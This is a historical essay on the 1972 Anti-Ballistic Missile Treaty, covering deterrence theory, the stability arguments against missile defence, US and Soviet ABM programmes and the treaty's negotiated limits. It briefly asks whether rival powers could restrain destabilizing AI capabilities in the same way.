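# The 1972 ABM Treaty as a Model for Restraining Destabilizing AI Capabilities

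## How a defence against missiles can make nuclear war more likely

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up the right to defend their national territories against each other's long-range nuclear missiles, with a few small exceptions. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Doubts about whether such defences would work contributed to the agreement, as did a less obvious worry about how the other side would respond to a defence that worked fairly well. People who study artificial intelligence have recently taken an interest in the treaty because two hostile powers agreed to leave a military technology largely unbuilt.

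### Missiles and retaliation

A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns for the first few minutes of its flight and then coasts towards its target. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can reach another continent and carries one or more nuclear warheads, which separate from the booster, travel through space and fall back through the atmosphere. The National Academies divide the flight into three phases in which a defence might intercept: boost, midcourse and terminal. Physics Today's *Boost Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* puts the midcourse phase, the longest, at 25 to 35 minutes. The extra time is of limited help to the defender because a single missile can release several warheads, and lightweight decoys are hard to tell from real warheads in the vacuum of space. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system consists of interceptors, launchers and radars designed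 to destroy the warheads.

For most of the nuclear age, the main protection against these missiles has been the threat to retaliate. In the speech *Mutual Deterrence*, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara (1967) defined the aim as a reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker "even after absorbing a surprise first strike". A country that would lose all its weapons in the opening attack cannot deter anyone, however many it owns in peacetime. Deterrence therefore depends on the second strike, which is retaliation by the forces that survive. McNamara used "first-strike capability" to mean the power to wipe out the victim's means of retaliating, not merely the ability to attack first, which every nuclear power has.

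McNamara said that the American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging over a megaton each, and that 400 of them would destroy more than a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. When both sides can do damage on this scale even after being struck first, they are mutually vulnerable. According to Time's *Upsetting a Delicate Balance*, decades of policy were based on the assumption that offence is good and defence is bad, which the article admitted sounds perverse.

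Two arguments support the claim that a defence against missiles can make nuclear war more likely. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, discussed them in a mid-1980s study under the names crisis stability and arms race stability. Crisis stability is the degree to which both sides' weapons reduce the incentive to use nuclear weapons first once a confrontation has begun. Arms race stability concerns the effect of a new deployment on how much, and how fast, the other side builds in peacetime. A weapon is destabilizing if it weakens either kind of stability. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) found that people who want to redefine "strategic stability" have never agreed on a single meaning. It listed these two conditions together as the narrowest of three definitions in use.

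Critics of missile defence say that it rewards the side that strikes first and provokes the rival to build more missiles. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), which is sceptical of both claims, says these concerns are why the United States has historically left its homeland vulnerable to a large Russian or Chinese attack.

### A worked example

Suppose countries A and B have 1,000 warheads each, and a surprise attack by A would destroy 90% of B's. Such an attack is more plausible if each missile carries several warheads that fly to separate targets, known as multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs). If B keeps its warheads on 100 missiles with ten on each, A has to destroy only 90 missiles. It can fire two warheads at each and still have 820 in reserve.

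B then fires its remaining 100 warheads. If A has no defence, all 100 land. That is a quarter of the number McNamara thought would destroy the Soviet Union as a modern society, and no sane leader would start a war expecting that much damage. But if A has an ABM system that can stop 100 warheads, B's retaliation fails completely.

The same system is nearly useless against a surprise attack. If B fires 1,000 missiles, A stops 100 of them and 900 land.

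| Warheads that land on A | A has no defence | A can stop 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A strikes first, B retaliates | 100 | 0 |
| B strikes first with everything | 1,000 | 900 |

Striking first reduces the number of warheads that land on A by 900, whether or not A has the defence. But the first hundred warheads to land do far more damage than the last hundred, because they fall on the largest cities and the last fall on whatever is left. The defence therefore helps A far more if A strikes first, when it cuts the number that land from 100 to none, than if A is struck first, when it cuts the number from 1,000 to 900.

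This is dangerous even if A does not want a war. B's leaders know that if they wait and A attacks, they will be unable to retaliate effectively, so in a bad enough crisis they have a reason to fire first. A's leaders can see this, which strengthens their own reason to strike first. Robert Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who called it "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Two governments that both prefer peace can end up at war this way, provided that striking first brings an advantage and each thinks war is likely anyway.

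Giving B the same defence does not help, because each side could then hope to escape retaliation, but only by striking first. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this the worst outcome it considered, and warned that it could arise even when the two defences were about equally good.

This result depends heavily on the numbers chosen. If each side has *N* warheads, a first strike destroys a fraction *k* of them, and the defence can stop *D*, then *N*(1 − *k*) − *D* retaliatory warheads land, or none if that number is negative. In the example, the defence is just large enough to stop every surviving warhead. If half of B's warheads are instead in submarines that A cannot find, 500 survive and 400 land, so the defence helps A very little. The United States in 1967 was closer to this second case. It had 656 missile launchers on 41 submarines, most of them hidden at sea at any moment, and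 McNamara denied that the Soviet Union could acquire a first-strike capability in the foreseeable future. A modest defence therefore mainly threatens a rival whose retaliatory forces are few or easy to hit.

The other complaint, about the arms race, follows from the same arithmetic. B still wants to be able to land 100 warheads on A after a first strike, as it could before A built its defence. Because the defence can intercept 100, B now needs 200 to survive, and if the strike destroys 90% of its force, it needs 2,000 to begin with. B must therefore add ten warheads for each one that A can intercept. A would then need a larger arsenal too, to keep destroying 90% of a force twice the size, and the race would continue. A is also worse off than before it built the defence, because an all-out attack by B would now land 1,900 warheads on it instead of 1,000.

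B has cheaper ways to respond, such as decoys and submarines, so the tenfold figure is an illustration rather than a forecast. McNamara still worried that a defence would prompt a buildup. In his September 1967 announcement, issued as a press release by the U.S. Department of Defense, he described an "action-reaction phenomenon" in which a heavy American ABM system would give the Soviets a strong motive to add enough offensive weapons to cancel it. In a *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson, he concluded that once the Soviets had reacted, the United States would have spent the money without lowering the risk of attack or meaningfully reducing the damage from one. William Burr (2001), in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, writes that policymakers a few years later saw the same spiral and expected the extra missiles, many of them with MIRVs, to raise pressure in time for more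 ABM sites.

Whether the spiral starts depends on cost. The Office of Technology Assessment quotes a test proposed by Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, that a defence must be "cost effective at the margin". If stopping one more warhead costs less than adding one, the rival gains nothing by building more and may eventually give up, but if it costs more, the rival has a reason to add warheads until they overwhelm the defence. The Office added that neither side would know the ratio of these costs at the outset. They might go through many expensive rounds of building before finding out.

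### Which defences are dangerous

Whether a missile defence makes a first strike more attractive depends on how capable it is. The Office of Technology Assessment considered four levels of capability, assuming that both sides had roughly the same. A defence that protects some missile silos should be mildly stabilizing, because it leaves more of the victim's weapons intact and so makes a first strike less attractive. A near-perfect defence of everything would also leave little reason to strike first. The risk comes from an intermediate defence, which can save most of a country's land-based missiles or many of its cities but not both. It is too weak to stop a planned attack but may be good enough to stop what the Office called a "ragged" retaliation, launched in disorder by what remains of a force that has just been hit.

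The danger also depends on what the interceptors protect. Interceptors that can cover only missiles help preserve a country's ability to retaliate, but if they cover only cities and leave the missiles exposed, each side has a reason to use its missiles before it loses them. Interceptors in orbit could be even more dangerous if each side's could shoot down the other's, because whichever side fired first would then be the only one with a shield.

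So a country that hopes to build a safe, near-perfect defence must first pass through the dangerous middle stage, possibly for many years. The Office gave this some weight, but it refused to say whether ABM deployments would on balance make war more or less likely. Answering that would take many hundreds of computer runs with different forces, and even then much would depend on how future leaders judged each other's intentions. The case against missile defence is sound reasoning about incentives, but nobody has measured how strongly those incentives influence a frightened government.

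### The case for defending anyway

Many people find this reasoning repugnant, and some of their objections are good. In March 1983 Reagan made it a long-term national goal to end the threat of ballistic missiles, and asked scientists for the means to make them "impotent and obsolete" (quoted in a government study held by the Reagan Library, 2025). There is also a moral objection. Mutual vulnerability gives a hostile government a say in whether a country's people survive, and Robert Peters (2026) argues in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that a government's first purpose is to protect its people.

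The doctrine also presumes that all rational leaders will be cautious, but some leaders may be neither cautious nor rational, as the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) objects. Nor can the threat of retaliation prevent an accidental or unauthorised launch. If a fault or a rogue officer launched one missile with ten warheads, the defence in the example would stop all ten, though it could do little against 1,000. According to Burr, the Nixon administration wanted its Safeguard system partly to stop accidental or small launches, whether from the Soviet Union or from a new nuclear power such as China.

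Peters extends this argument to small, deliberate attacks. An enemy that wants to frighten the United States out of a regional war might fire at a handful of targets and hope for a restrained response. If the United States can stop 100 warheads, the enemy would have to fire more than 100 to hit anything reliably, and an attack of that size looks like the start of all-out war. The enemy may then decide not to fire at all. The worked example leaves out such cases, which are arguably more likely than the ones it covers.

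Peters is less persuasive on the two standard complaints against missile defence. In response to the claim that defences tempt their owner to strike, Peters observes that the United States held a large nuclear advantage for the first fifteen years of the Cold War and never used it. That is evidence about American intentions, but the crisis argument depends on what the other side believes about those intentions. The Office of Technology Assessment said that an American lead in defences would add to stability *if* the Soviets could be persuaded that American policy ruled out a pre-emptive attack. Americans were not easy to persuade about Soviet intentions either. The Heritage Foundation, one of the best-known advocates of missile defence, made both complaints about a Soviet system in *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?* (SDI, the Strategic Defense Initiative, was Reagan's research programme on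 missile defence). It warned that the Soviets could strike first and use their defence to limit the damage from retaliation, and it urged the United States to build missiles able to get through.

On the arms race, Peters quotes Harold Brown, a later Secretary of Defense, on the Soviets: "When we build, they build, when we stop, they build." Peters adds that American restraint has never produced restraint in return without a formal agreement. Schelling would have partly disagreed. In 1960 he pointed to a halt in nuclear testing that both sides appeared to be keeping without a treaty, though nobody could be sure without inspections. But if Peters is right, that is a reason to put restraint in writing, as the two governments did in 1972.

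Peters's newest argument is that, with three large nuclear powers, any two might together manage a disarming strike on the third that neither could manage alone, so the third may want defences to protect its second strike. The two-country example doesn't cover this case. Peters concedes that a country armed well enough to face two rivals could look like a first-strike threat to each of them, and that weapons alone may not produce stability among three powers.

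### What enemies gain from arms control

If defences can hurt both sides, both may be better off without them, even if their governments detest each other. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, argued that the Americans and the Russians had a common interest in reducing the advantage of striking first, because that advantage makes war more likely even when both sides have it. A country may gain by giving up some of its ability to launch a surprise attack if its enemy does the same. This did not require the two sides to trust each other. Schelling thought that pretending to do so would get in the way, and compared the arrangement to ancient despots exchanging hostages.

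Arms control in this sense differs from disarmament, and could even mean having more weapons of a kind that survives attack and cannot disarm the other side. In 1961 Schelling and Morton Halperin gave it three aims, which the Stimson Center quotes: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the violence if war comes anyway. *The Purposes of Arms Control* finds that governments also negotiate to gain an advantage over the rival, or as a step towards abolishing weapons altogether, and that successful agreements have tended to serve several purposes.

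There are two standing doubts about this approach. The first is that it may address the wrong cause of war. Jervis contrasts 1914, which seemed to fit the model of mutual fear, with 1939, when war came even though Britain had taken full account of Germany's supposed security needs. If aggressive states are the main danger, making their forces safe from attack makes little sense as a way to keep the peace. Jervis answers that even a highly aggressive adversary can stumble into a war it does not want, so the two sides still have something to agree on, though less. The second doubt is whether anyone can sort weapons into stabilizing and destabilizing kinds in a way that stays accurate. Schelling saw this problem early. A satellite that gives both sides reassuring warning may turn out a year later to be an excellent aid to targeting, and by the time negotiators have settled what to ban, new analysis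 may show that they chose wrongly.

Schelling nonetheless thought it useful to ask which technologies, available to both sides, one wishes had never been invented. Some writers now ask this about AI, using four terms that need defining. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model on data. It depends on chips and electricity, which outsiders can in principle count, so people often propose limiting it. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Automated AI research means AI systems designing and training their successors, which could let a country with a slight lead widen it quickly.

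A government might fear a rival's superintelligence much as B fears A's interceptors, because it would have no effective answer. It might be tempted to act before the rival's system is built, or to race to build its own. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar temptation over missile defences, and for thirty years they left those defences mostly unbuilt. Could the United States and China do the same with some part of AI, for the same reasons and with no more trust between them?

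## 1955 to 1971: why both governments came to accept limits on missile defence

In the 1950s neither government was looking to give up missile defences. The US Army began work on Nike Zeus, its first ABM system, in 1955, but worked slowly until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. Annual spending then jumped, reaching $237 million in the 1959 fiscal year. By late 1959 the Army wanted 120 batteries, costing $13 billion to $14 billion. President Eisenhower refused to build them, and Presidents Kennedy and Johnson at first refused too. McNamara set out the reasons in the draft memorandum he wrote for Johnson in late 1966.

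### How an attacker could beat the American systems

Zeus interceptors were slow, so their crews would have had to fire while the incoming warhead was still in space among its decoys, before air resistance could separate them by slowing the lighter decoys first. The radars turned mechanically to follow their targets, and each could handle only a few at once, so an attacker could overwhelm a battery by sending more objects than it could track. The Army also planned to fire three interceptors at every incoming missile, which made even a successful defence expensive.

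*The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010) reports that McNamara turned the Army down again in 1963 and started a new programme, Nike-X. Its Sprint interceptor could climb to 80,000 feet in ten seconds, so the defenders could wait for the atmosphere to strip away the simpler decoys before launching. Its phased-array radars steered their beams electronically and could track far more objects than radars that had to turn.

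Sprint was built for speed, which limited its range, so a battery protected an area only about 25 miles in radius. An attacker could strike an undefended city, or explode warheads on the ground outside a defended one and let the fallout drift in. In 1965 the Pentagon therefore added a long-range interceptor, Spartan, with a range of more than 400 nautical miles. About a dozen Spartan batteries would give the whole country some protection. But Spartan intercepted warheads in space, so it was vulnerable to decoys, as Zeus had been.

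Spartan was also more exposed to blackout, in which a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere creates a region that radar cannot penetrate. The attacker could cause one by setting off a warhead early, and the defender's own nuclear-armed interceptors would cause others. The blackout region is larger at high altitude and for low-frequency radars, such as those that would find Spartan's targets. Higher frequencies would help but make a long-range radar more expensive. McNamara admitted that nobody in Washington knew how many explosions the Soviets would need. Programmers would also have to write software in advance for every way the battle might unfold, and they could test it against a very large attack only in simulation.

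Some experts were more hopeful. A task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board (1966) concluded that the United States could quickly deploy a defence and keep it effective with upgrades against China and possibly the Soviet Union.

### The defence of Moscow

The Soviet Union started building sooner, with a design closer to Zeus than to Nike-X. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* (2002), work around Moscow began in 1962 or 1963, with a plan for 128 interceptors in eight complexes. Construction slowed in 1968, and by 1970 only 64 interceptors were in place. Air Power Australia describes an earlier concept with 32 launch sites, a number the designers had halved by 1964.

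American analysts thought poorly of the system. Its interceptor, known in the West as Galosh, was slow, and there was no faster interceptor like Sprint to back it up. The tracking radars turned mechanically, and the defences did not cover every direction from which American submarines could fire. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012) translated a secret Soviet document in which officials judged that even the improved version of the 1970s could stop only a single ballistic missile from some directions, or up to six shorter-range missiles from West Germany.

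Washington nonetheless prepared for a much better Soviet defence. The Soviets were also building a second network, mostly in the north-west, and American intelligence agencies disagreed about whether it was meant to stop aircraft or missiles. McNamara planned as though the Soviets would have ABM systems around their major cities by the early 1970s. As a hedge against both these systems and Soviet MIRVs, he sped up the Poseidon submarine missile and ordered Minuteman III missiles with three MIRV warheads each. The action-reaction cycle he feared had therefore already begun, with the Americans reacting to a nationwide Soviet defence that was never built.

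### The price of one more warhead

McNamara's main objection to a large American defence would have applied even if the technology worked. The Pentagon estimated how many Americans would die in an all-out war in 1976 if the Soviets struck first, both with no defence and with each of two versions of Nike-X. Both versions would have covered the country with Spartans and added Sprints around the largest cities. The Pentagon assumed that the equipment would perform well and that the government would also improve its fallout shelters and air defences.

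| Nike-X deployment | Cost to build | US deaths if the Soviets do not react | US deaths if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 million | – |
| Sprints at 25 cities | $9.9 billion | 15 million | 90 million |
| Sprints at 50 cities | $19.4 billion | 10 million | 75 million |

The Soviet reaction in the last column is 200 extra mobile missiles against the smaller defence, or 650 against the larger. TIME's *THE ABM* reported that General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that a full defence might save 50 million to 80 million American lives. McNamara's own figures were even higher if the Soviets did not respond, and the two men disagreed mainly about whether they would.

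According to McNamara, the cost to the Soviets of offsetting an American missile defence depended on how many Americans their leaders thought they had to be able to kill to deter an attack. If 22 million was enough, they could offset $4 of American defence with $1 of missiles. At 44 million, they would have to match American spending dollar for dollar. At 66 million, they would have to spend about $1.67 for every American dollar.

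McNamara believed that the Soviets needed essentially the same deterrent as the Americans, and in public he illustrated the American deterrent with the loss of more than a third of the Soviet population. A third of Americans in 1976 would have been around 70 million people. By that standard, defence cost less than the offence needed to offset it, which is a problem for his argument. His conclusion can still hold, but it depends on two other points he made. He warned that such defensive systems usually cost 50% to 100% more than the estimate, and a doubling would make the cost ratio favour the Soviets again. He also thought it a "virtual certainty" that the Soviets would do whatever was needed to keep their deterrent.

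In January 1967, McNamara conceded to senators in secret testimony that the country could afford a $40 billion system, according to a newspaper report, *U.S. NUCLEAR POWER* (Papers Past). His case against building it therefore rested less on cost than on his prediction that the Soviets would offset any defence.

### Glassboro and the light defence

If the Soviets were bound to react, the obvious course was to ask them to stop too. Johnson and McNamara tried this in June 1967, when they met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused" by McNamara's lunchtime talk on why missile defences were destabilizing.

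Kosygin answered that the trouble came mainly from offensive weapons, and asked what mankind could hope to gain from banning defences but not offensive missiles. He was "still shocked" by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones, and he complained that the Americans were taking a commercial approach. These remarks come from Benjamin Read's State Department summary, *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*.

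Kosygin seems to have understood the argument against missile defence. In a British record of other talks, held by the National Security Archive, he said that he fully understood the technicalities and costs of ABM systems. His position also suited the side with fewer warheads. On McNamara's projections, the United States would have 6,931 missile warheads in 1976 and the Soviet Union at most 1,608, so a ban on defences alone would have left the Americans far ahead. McNamara replied that he wanted to limit both kinds of weapon. Johnson asked repeatedly when and where talks could begin, but Kosygin would not name a date. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 25 June records that he thought any discussion of cutting military budgets could only be academic while the war in Vietnam went on.

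Three months later, in San Francisco, McNamara argued against a heavy ABM system and then announced a light one, called Sentinel, aimed at China. Halperin (2011), in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, calls this the most puzzling event in the decision. Spinardi explains it mostly by politics. Johnson feared that Republicans would accuse him in the 1968 election of allowing an "ABM gap", and China, which had just tested its first hydrogen bomb, provided a reason to build something. The announcement is a little less puzzling given that McNamara had already recommended a light defence in his 1966 memorandum. He thought that for about $4 billion it could cut American deaths from an attack by 25 Chinese missiles from 5 million to none.

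McNamara still wanted a deal with Moscow and called it no less urgent than before, according to Canada Declassified's *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release*. An expert at the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, told TIME that Sentinel's value was diplomatic because the United States had been "missing a card" and Sentinel provided it.

In the best-known technical critique, published in Scientific American in March 1968, the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe argued that even China could get past a light defence with cheap decoys, clouds of metal wire to confuse radar, and explosions to black it out. They also expected the light system to create demands for a heavy one. McNamara had privately made a similar prediction about a larger system. He thought people in places such as Tampa and Birmingham would ask why their taxes were protecting New York, and that the bill would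 reach $40 billion over ten years.

### Safeguard and the tied vote

Ten of the fifteen areas chosen for Sentinel bases were major urban centres, and people who lived nearby worried about their safety. Critics called the bases "megaton magnets" because they expected them to draw Soviet fire. Others feared that the interceptors' own warheads might explode by accident. Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defence secretary, halted work on Sentinel in February 1969.

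Nixon revived it five weeks later as Safeguard, with up to twelve sites, the first two beside Minuteman missile fields in Montana and North Dakota. The equipment had barely changed. Silos are easier to defend than cities, but Safeguard's supporters disagreed about whether defending silos was its main purpose. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the president that they fell into at least two camps. One wanted to protect the missiles and do little for the cities, to avoid provoking an arms race. The other saw Safeguard as a first step towards limiting the damage from a Soviet attack. Spinardi finds the government's decision to approve Safeguard more mysterious than its later decision to scrap it.

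For years Congress had voted money for missile defence that presidents then declined to spend. But in March 1969 Bryce Harlow, one of Nixon's advisers, estimated that the Senate would reject the revised plan by 58 votes to 42. Outside scientists had begun to testify, many of them against the plan, and every former presidential science adviser opposed it. The White House looked for scientists who supported it. Kissinger sent Harlow a list of those "who probably favor the ABM", though its title described their views as unbiased.

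Wildavsky (1969) noticed in *The Politics of ABM* that supporters of the ABM, who had tended to believe in nuclear deterrence, now led the attack on it, while opponents on the left, who had doubted deterrence, now defended it. On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in its favour.

### A bargaining chip

Kissinger wanted an ABM system, and in a private memo to Nixon in May 1969, which Burr published with other declassified records, he advised that a ban was "probably not in our interest" because it would leave the Soviets better able to retaliate after an American first strike. He doubted that a president would be as resolute in a crisis if the Soviets could hit back harder. Supporters of mutual vulnerability want both sides to hesitate in this way, but Kissinger saw American hesitation as a disadvantage.

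He and Nixon also saw Safeguard as a bargaining chip. The Soviets were worried about it, so they might accept limits on their offensive missiles in exchange for limits on American defences. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969, and the following April the American delegates offered, as one option, to let each side defend only its capital. Burr suspects that the White House expected a refusal, which would have helped it get more money for Safeguard. Instead the Soviet delegates showed interest. Laird worried that if this leaked, Congress would be even less willing to fund Safeguard.

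Safeguard, the American bargaining chip, was also worth very little as a defence. In January 1971 two of Kissinger's aides, Wayne Smith and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, told him that against the worst threat planners foresaw for 1979, four Safeguard sites would save only about 10 more Minuteman missiles, out of a force of 1,000, than no defence at all. In 1966 McNamara had expected a light defence to save about 260 against the strongest threat in the official intelligence estimates for 1974. The two calculations assume different Soviet forces, so both may be sound, but a defence is hard to justify when its value depends so heavily on what the enemy builds next. The aides still wanted to continue with Safeguard because it might influence the Soviet position in the talks.

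In March 1971 the Americans proposed four sites for themselves and one for the Soviets, who thought this absurd and asked why the Americans would not agree to defend only the capitals. The Americans later reduced their demand to three sites, and then to two. On 30 August Kissinger admitted to Harold Brown, then a member of the delegation, that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites". He wanted to keep asking for them because the administration had already asked Congress for the money, and because the demand would put pressure on the Soviets. He also said he could not understand how he had come to accept the option of limiting defences to the capitals.

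### Why the two sides agreed

By then Soviet opinion had changed considerably since Glassboro. In the first round of SALT, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, worried that ABM systems were destabilizing, much as McNamara had told Kosygin at Glassboro. Kosygin had refused to limit defences on their own in 1967, but by early 1971 the Soviets wanted to deal with defences first. Kissinger insisted on negotiating a freeze on offensive weapons at the same time. The Soviets agreed, and Nixon announced the arrangement on 20 May.

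Why the Soviets changed their minds is much less clear. In August 1970, CIA analysts thought the Soviets had cut back the Moscow system because they recognised that a determined attack could saturate it or exhaust its interceptors, which fits the suspicion that states give up only what does not work. The Soviets may also have feared American technology. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better system than anything the Soviets could build, and Soviet engineers may have thought so too. Semenov may also have meant what he said. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the historian John Maurer calls the evidence on Soviet motives "limited and mixed", and sees some reason to think the leadership still wanted a margin of superiority.

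The American record does not support the common explanation that both governments accepted the treaty because they had come to believe in mutual vulnerability. Gerard Smith, who led the delegation, and William Rogers, the secretary of state, did think ABM systems were destabilizing and wanted to stop them. But Laird and Packard wanted as many as Congress would fund. By the autumn of 1969 they had concluded that Congress would not pay for twelve sites, and they began to favour strict limits, which would hold the Soviets to whatever the Senate would allow the Americans. When the Senate seemed more willing to fund ABM sites in 1970, they regretted the offer of strict limits and pushed for the four-to-one ratio.

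Maurer writes that Smith sought stability and Laird sought advantage. A third group, which wanted disarmament, embraced the treaty mainly in the 1980s, when campaigners argued that limits on defences would allow deep cuts in missiles.

The belief in mutual vulnerability still mattered, probably most of all in the Senate. Opponents of missile defence there had heard it from the scientists, along with complaints about cost and technical failings, and without their votes Laird would have had much less reason to settle for limits. But the two governments could reach an agreement without everyone sharing the belief, as long as each preferred limits to what it expected without them. Laird expected Soviet defences with few American ones to match them, and the Soviets may have expected American defences better than their own.

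Support of this kind lasts only as long as the expectations behind it. Smith wanted permanent limits, but Laird and Packard wanted to hold the Soviets back while American engineers improved their designs. Those who sought an American advantage insisted on keeping the right to test ABM systems and to withdraw from the treaty. By the summer of 1971, American officials were arguing about whether to ban defences that nobody had yet built, such as lasers.

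## 1971 to 1974: what the treaty banned and how it drew its lines

The argument over lasers was about how broadly the treaty should apply. Every ABM system in 1971 used interceptors, launchers and radars. If the negotiators had limited only those, either country could have covered its territory with some other device that did the same job. Banning anything able to stop a long-range missile would have prevented that, but it would also have meant giving up weapons that nobody had designed and whose value nobody could judge.

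### Inventions not yet made

The American delegation asked Washington for guidance in July. J. Graham Parsons, who represented the State Department in the talks, admitted that laser weapons sounded like "Buck Rogers" science fiction, but sympathised with Pentagon officials who thought it unwise to block new technology by treaty. Seymour Weiss, another State Department official, doubted that the threat of retaliation would deter a "madman" and wanted to keep the laser option open. Nixon at first tentatively decided that the agreement should not prohibit future ABM systems, according to the National Security Council's *Further Instructions for the Strategic Arms Limitations Talks at Helsinki (SALT V)* (1971), dated 20 July. If the Soviets asked, the delegates were to take no position.

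Gerard Smith then appealed to Nixon through Kissinger, asking whether the United States wanted lasting stability or just a "temporary truce" until better defences came along (Smith, 1971, *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*). Officials were considering a proposal to let lasers replace radars but not interceptors. Smith pointed out that the Soviets could then build a nationwide network of sensors while the Americans were insisting on tight limits on radars. The Americans were also trying hard to stop the Soviets from turning anti-aircraft missiles into ABM systems, and that effort would look foolish if the Soviets could deploy a new kind of ABM system wherever they liked.

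At a meeting on 9 August the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed any restriction, and Kissinger wanted to put off the decision because future systems would not matter in practice until the 1980s. Packard supported restrictions, although he had earlier wanted as many ABM sites as Congress would fund. Burr thinks Packard's support may have been decisive. Within days Nixon told the delegates to seek a ban on deploying ABM systems that used anything other than interceptors, launchers and radars. He also told them to seek a ban on even developing or testing systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Neither ban would stop American research on fixed, land-based lasers. Nixon forbade detailed discussion of future systems so that the Soviets would not notice how interested his administration was in them.

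The Soviets resisted for months. Aleksandr Shchukin, one of their negotiators, said in November that no serious treaty had ever prohibited "something unknown". In December he asked why anyone should ban a new device that could do the same job better and more cheaply. The question was fair, since he was not proposing to use such devices for a nationwide defence. But the two sides were planning to limit defences by counting interceptors, and a laser that can fire repeatedly has no obvious equivalent in interceptors.

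Raymond Garthoff, the American delegation's executive secretary, and Oleg Grinevsky of the Soviet foreign ministry settled most of this in small private meetings. On 20 December they needed a phrase to link the definition of an ABM system to the list of its parts. Grinevsky suggested "consisting of", and Garthoff proposed "currently consisting of". With the added word, Article II defines an ABM system by its purpose, countering strategic ballistic missiles in flight, and lists interceptors, launchers and radars only as its current parts.

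The Soviets still rejected a separate article on future systems, but they agreed to a side statement. On 1 February 1972 Grinevsky telephoned Garthoff to say his delegation would probably accept the American text if it included the phrase "based on other physical principles". The text became Agreed Statement D, one of seven that the heads of the delegations initialled along with the treaty. All seven appear in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972). Under Statement D, if either country created a system based on other physical principles, with parts "capable of substituting for" interceptors, launchers or radars, the two governments would discuss specific limits on it and adopt them by amending the treaty.

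Neither country could deploy an ABM system based on new technology until the two had agreed on limits for it. William Rogers, the secretary of state, gave this reading in the article-by-article explanation that the State Department (1972) prepared for the Senate. Either side could add a new device that helped a radar but could not replace one. The treaty was less clear about whether a country could build and test a laser in space without deploying it, and the Reagan administration exploited that ambiguity in 1985.

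### The permitted sites

Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, formally the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972), in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Senate approved it by 88 to 2. In Article I, each government promises not to deploy ABM systems to defend its national territory and not to provide "a base" for such a defence. Rogers explained that a base would include a network of radars suitable for such a defence, even if they were built for something else.

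The Soviets proposed an explicit ban on territorial defence. American delegates suspected them of offering a broad promise to avoid the specific limits on radars and future systems that Washington wanted. Smith was still pleased, and told Kissinger that the proposal was "evidence" that Moscow accepted the theory of mutual deterrence. Both interpretations may be right, since the Soviets could have accepted the theory and still disliked detailed limits.

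The number of exceptions took longer. In April 1972 the two delegations went cross-country skiing in Lapland, and on the flight back to Helsinki Garthoff, Grinevsky and another Soviet official worked out a compromise under which each country could defend its capital and one missile field. Brezhnev read the proposal aloud to Kissinger in Moscow a few days later. Kissinger showed some irritation, jokingly calling Garthoff "an adviser to your delegation", but he accepted the proposal, perhaps because Laird had already suggested something similar. Article III sets these limits for each country:

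| | Around the capital | Around a missile field |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of the area | 150 km | 150 km |
| Launchers | 100 | 100 |
| Interceptors at launch sites | 100 | 100 |
| Radars | Any number, within six complexes up to 3 km across | Two large phased-array radars and 18 smaller ones |

The radius had been 75 kilometres in earlier drafts. Soviet missile fields held fewer launchers than American ones, so the Soviets asked for a larger circle to protect a comparable number. The centres of a country's two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, which made it harder to connect them into a wider defence.

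Both countries could keep what they had nearly finished. The Soviets kept the Moscow system, and the Americans kept the Safeguard site near Grand Forks, North Dakota, but had to abandon the one they had started in Montana. Neither had begun work on its other permitted site. Congress would not pay to defend Washington, and the Soviets had little interest in defending a missile field.

On 3 July 1974, Nixon and Brezhnev signed a protocol that cut the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union chose Moscow and the United States chose Grand Forks. Each could change its choice once by dismantling its existing site and giving notice during one of the treaty's five-yearly reviews. The cut was easy to agree on because neither government expected to build a second site. Congress soon ended the Grand Forks programme, which left the United States with no working ABM system. The site has been inactive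 since 1976, according to the research organisation NTI.

### Radars

Interceptors are small enough to make in a factory and store out of sight. A large phased-array radar is the size of a building and takes years to construct, and satellites can photograph it long before it works. The interceptors of the time needed such radars to find and track their targets. A country planning a breakout, meaning a rapid move from apparent compliance to a banned capability before the other side can respond, would therefore have to start with the radars. If the treaty limited them tightly, the other side would have years of warning.

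Both countries also used large radars to warn of attack, track satellites and watch each other's missile tests. The negotiators therefore had to say how powerful a radar could be before it counted as a possible part of an ABM system.

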